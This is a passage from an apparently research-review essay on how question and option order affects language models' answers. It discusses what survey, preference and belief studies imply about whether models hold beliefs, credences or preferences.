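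| Opinion formed during the answer | Answers vary between runs, even in the same order | Follow-up questions after the same reasoning get matching answers |

The log-odds model used earlier for judges shows why many runs help. Here t is the language model's leaning towards "yes", and b is still the advantage of the first option. If t is 0 and b is 3, the language model answers "yes" 95% of the time when "yes" comes first and 5% when it comes second. If t is 1.5 and b is still 3, it answers "yes" 99% and 18% of the time. The more common answer changes with order in both cases, but in the second case the language model would answer "yes" 82% of the time without the position bias, so it has a leaning that the bias obscures.

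Asking one question repeatedly in each order cannot distinguish ignorance from near-indifference, because t is close to zero in both cases. Someone who has never heard of two towns and someone who knows they are almost the same size may both guess which is larger, but only the second can reliably say that each is larger than a certain village.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets order effects as a learned way of expressing indifference when a prompt forces a choice. If GPT-4o picks the outcome labeled A in both orders, it has picked each outcome once, which averages to 50-50. For many models, a single scale of preferences fit the choices much better after averaging over both orders. This is good evidence that models can have preferences despite order effects, but weaker evidence that choosing by position expresses indifference, since an ordinary position bias would also decide close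 choices and cancel out in the average.

Some later evidence is consistent with near-indifference. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave 30 models choices between a short-term and a long-term option at ten time horizons. Order effects were concentrated at certain horizons (20 to 50 years for Claude models). The two options may have been most closely matched at those horizons.

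Older results fit less well. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) reports that reversing the options had a larger effect on two Llama 2 models when they were less uncertain (correlations of −0.85 and −0.78). But a model that nearly always picks the option in the same position will look certain in any single order, so low uncertainty does not show that it has a firm opinion.

A model may also form an opinion as it answers. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies how a model's earlier answers affect its later ones, and suggests that these effects can differ between models, releases, and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Weakening the link between answers also changed some models' answers to questions asked on their own. So removing the influence of earlier answers does not necessarily reveal an opinion the model already had.

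### Order effects in human surveys

Question order also changes people's survey answers, sometimes by a lot. Survey researchers often randomize the order to deal with this, and they do not conclude that their respondents have no beliefs. If order effects don't rule out belief in people, anyone who thinks they do in models needs to explain why.

One possible explanation is that the human effects have more structure. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) tests models against a pattern found in human surveys. If one group answers question A before question B and another answers B first, the share of people who say yes to one question and no to the other should be the same in both groups, even if order changes the share who say yes to each. For example, the first group might have 50% answering yes twice, 20% no twice and 30% one of each, while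 the second has 40%, 30% and 30%. A model that always says yes to both questions also passes this test, so passing is weak evidence of human-like judgment.

The comparison with people has other limits. A survey respondent usually answers once, in one order, so surveys measure order effects by comparing groups and don't show how many individuals would have changed their answers. A tester can reset a model to the same starting state and ask again in the other order. An earlier question may also change the meaning of a later one, in which case a changed answer is not a mistake.

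In some tests, question order affected models but had no clear effect on people. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked for the probability of a claim before and after seeing some evidence, and for the probability of the evidence if the claim were true or false. Two models gave substantially different probabilities depending on whether the questions about the evidence came first or last. In an earlier human study, the median probability given for the claim was 80% before the evidence and 90% after it in either order.

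*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) asked about affordable housing nearby and far away. Reversing the order of the questions shifted a measure of the effect of distance by 0.100 to 0.367 in four models. The human shift was 0.036 and not significant, but its margin of error included the shifts of two of the models. The researchers did not compare models with people directly, so they do not claim that the models were more sensitive to order. In a different task, from *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), reversing the order of two questions about the probable result of a game made little difference to the predictions of OpenAI's o3.

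### Models' answers to surveys

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They recorded the probability of each answer letter and averaged over different orders of the options. Every model had a substantial bias involving the letter A. After averaging, models without instruction training gave all the options on each question almost equal probability. Instruction-trained models varied more from question to question, but even GPT-4's answers were closer to uniform than to the census figures on 19 of the 25 questions.

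Near-uniform answers suggest that a model has no opinion, and on many of these questions it should not have one. The survey includes questions about the respondent's own sex, income and health insurance, and a language model has none of these. The study is strong evidence against using such answers to infer which population a model represents, but much weaker evidence about whether models have beliefs about the world.

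Questions about values have a similar problem. A survey might ask how important religion is in the respondent's life, with 1 for "very important" and 4 for "not at all important". *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) gives a version with this scale reversed. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed scales for models that answered as liberals or conservatives. With prompted personas, the reversal lowered the average answer, measured from 0 to 1, from 0.48 to 0.26 for liberals and from 0.44 to 0.27 for conservatives. Reversing the scale therefore changed the averages far more than switching the persona did, though the two personas may still have differed on individual questions.

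### Stated preferences

Position bias can make a model appear to have a preference it lacks. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) used models' choices to estimate how much they would pay for particular features. Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, so its choices could not be used to estimate how much it valued the features. GPT-4o showed little or no order bias.

More capable models can choose quite consistently. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) examined seven models' choices in four areas, including countries and policies, and fitted one ranking per model in each area. On pairs left out of the fitting, the rankings predicted 94.4% of choices on average and at least 88.9% in every case.

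Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that a single ranking misses some of the structure in models' choices. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four areas, using four wordings and both orders of each pair. One task was to choose who should die in a car accident. GPT-OSS-20B tended to choose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured choosing the old woman over the athlete.

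Chance alone can produce a few such cycles, so the researchers tested a condition that holds whenever choices come from one ranking plus random noise. For example, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A should beat C at least 80% of the time. The models violated this condition more than chance would explain, even with the wording and order held fixed. Averaging over orders would therefore not remove all the inconsistency.

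Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's choices are a mixture of several consistent rankings. A mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did, although they acknowledge that correlated noise could produce similar results. Their finding does not contradict the 94.4% figure, which allows for systematic exceptions and comes from different models and items.

### Smolin and Wilder's test of belief

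Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single belief can account for a model's answers to many different questions. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the hidden-role game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how probable the claim was, one as a number, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these asked only for the decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Four gave a probability above which the model should act, four offered a bet, and four said how much worse one possible error was than the other.

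The researchers matched these last three groups. Suppose a bet gains r points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when

p × r > 1 − p, which means p > 1/(r + 1)

With r = 2, the threshold is one third, so a model should accept this bet exactly when it would follow an instruction to screen patients whose risk is above 33.3%. The same threshold applies if missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient.

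Smolin and Wilder then assumed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For each yes-or-no decision,

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

They estimated α and β separately for each prompt and required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes action more likely. For cases not used in the fitting, they estimated z from the three probability answers to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions to predict the probability answers. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5.

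The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. In the best models, the stated probability alone achieved more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. The strongest models also responded similarly to the three matched kinds of decision, whereas weaker ones often needed a higher probability before accepting a bet. On an interpretationist account, this is good evidence that capable models have beliefs about such cases. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all these results and still deny that z is a belief.

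However, the experiment did not vary order. In the published prompts, every yes-or-no decision lists acting as option A, and the facts about a case stay in the same order. A constant preference for option A would change α but would not lower the concordance. It would also shift the threshold probability at which a model starts to act. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model with published thresholds, these were close to the instructed ones, which suggests that it had no large constant preference for option A. But the results do not show whether z would change if the patient's details came in a different order.

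The researchers did find that beliefs shift during reasoning. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Decisions were also generally easier to predict from probabilities given after the same reasoning than from those given after different reasoning about the same case.

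The same method could test whether a belief depends on the order of the evidence. A tester would estimate z from answers given under one ordering and use it to predict decisions made under another. If the predictions were as accurate as they are within a single ordering, the model would hold the same belief under both. If they were much worse, the belief would belong to what Smolin and Wilder call an instance, meaning a model together with the text it has been given. An instance that has read the record in one order might believe that the patient is ill, while another instance of the same model believes the opposite. This answers the sceptic, since each instance can treat the claim consistently. But a tester who has questioned only one instance has not established what the model as a whole believes.

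### The evidence that three claims need

The claim that a model believes p requires the model to give the same answer across a stated number of orderings, apart from changes that would occur if the same prompt were repeated. Its answers must also match when the wording or format changes, and its decisions must fit those answers. A model that meets these conditions may still change its answer occasionally, as a person may. If a model doesn't meet them, a narrower claim may still be true, such as that it affirms p when the most important evidence comes first.

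The reversal curse limits what a tester can infer from such a belief. A model might name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother under every ordering, yet fail to name him when asked who her son is. It might well still say yes if asked whether she is his mother, because that question supplies both names. People have similar gaps, as when someone understands a foreign word but cannot produce it. It may therefore be fair to say the model believes she is his mother, but not to expect it to use that belief whenever her name comes up.

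The claim that a model "assigns p 70 percent" requires a number that stays near 70% across orderings and choices that fit it. At 70%, a model trying to maximize its points should accept an even bet on p. It should refuse a bet that gains 1 point if p is true and loses 4 if p is false, because that bet is worth taking only above 80%. If the number averages 70% but ranges from 50% to 90%, reporting the range is more accurate than reporting the average. Whether even a stable number is a credence depends on what a credence is. A behaviourist treats a credence as a summary of choices, so consistent choices are the main evidence for one. Keeling and Street think that researchers usually mean a real mental state that helps explain behaviour, and consistent answers are not conclusive evidence of such a state.

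The claim that a model prefers X to Y holds only if the model chooses X more often than Y after correction for position. An even split could mean indifference or no preference at all, so a tester should also compare each option with others that are clearly better or worse. If the model prefers X to Y and Y to Z but Z to X, the claim may still hold for X and Y, but the three preferences do not form an overall ranking. Saying that a model prefers something also suggests that it would work to get it, which choices on a questionnaire cannot establish. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found a gap between models' preference rankings and their behaviour.
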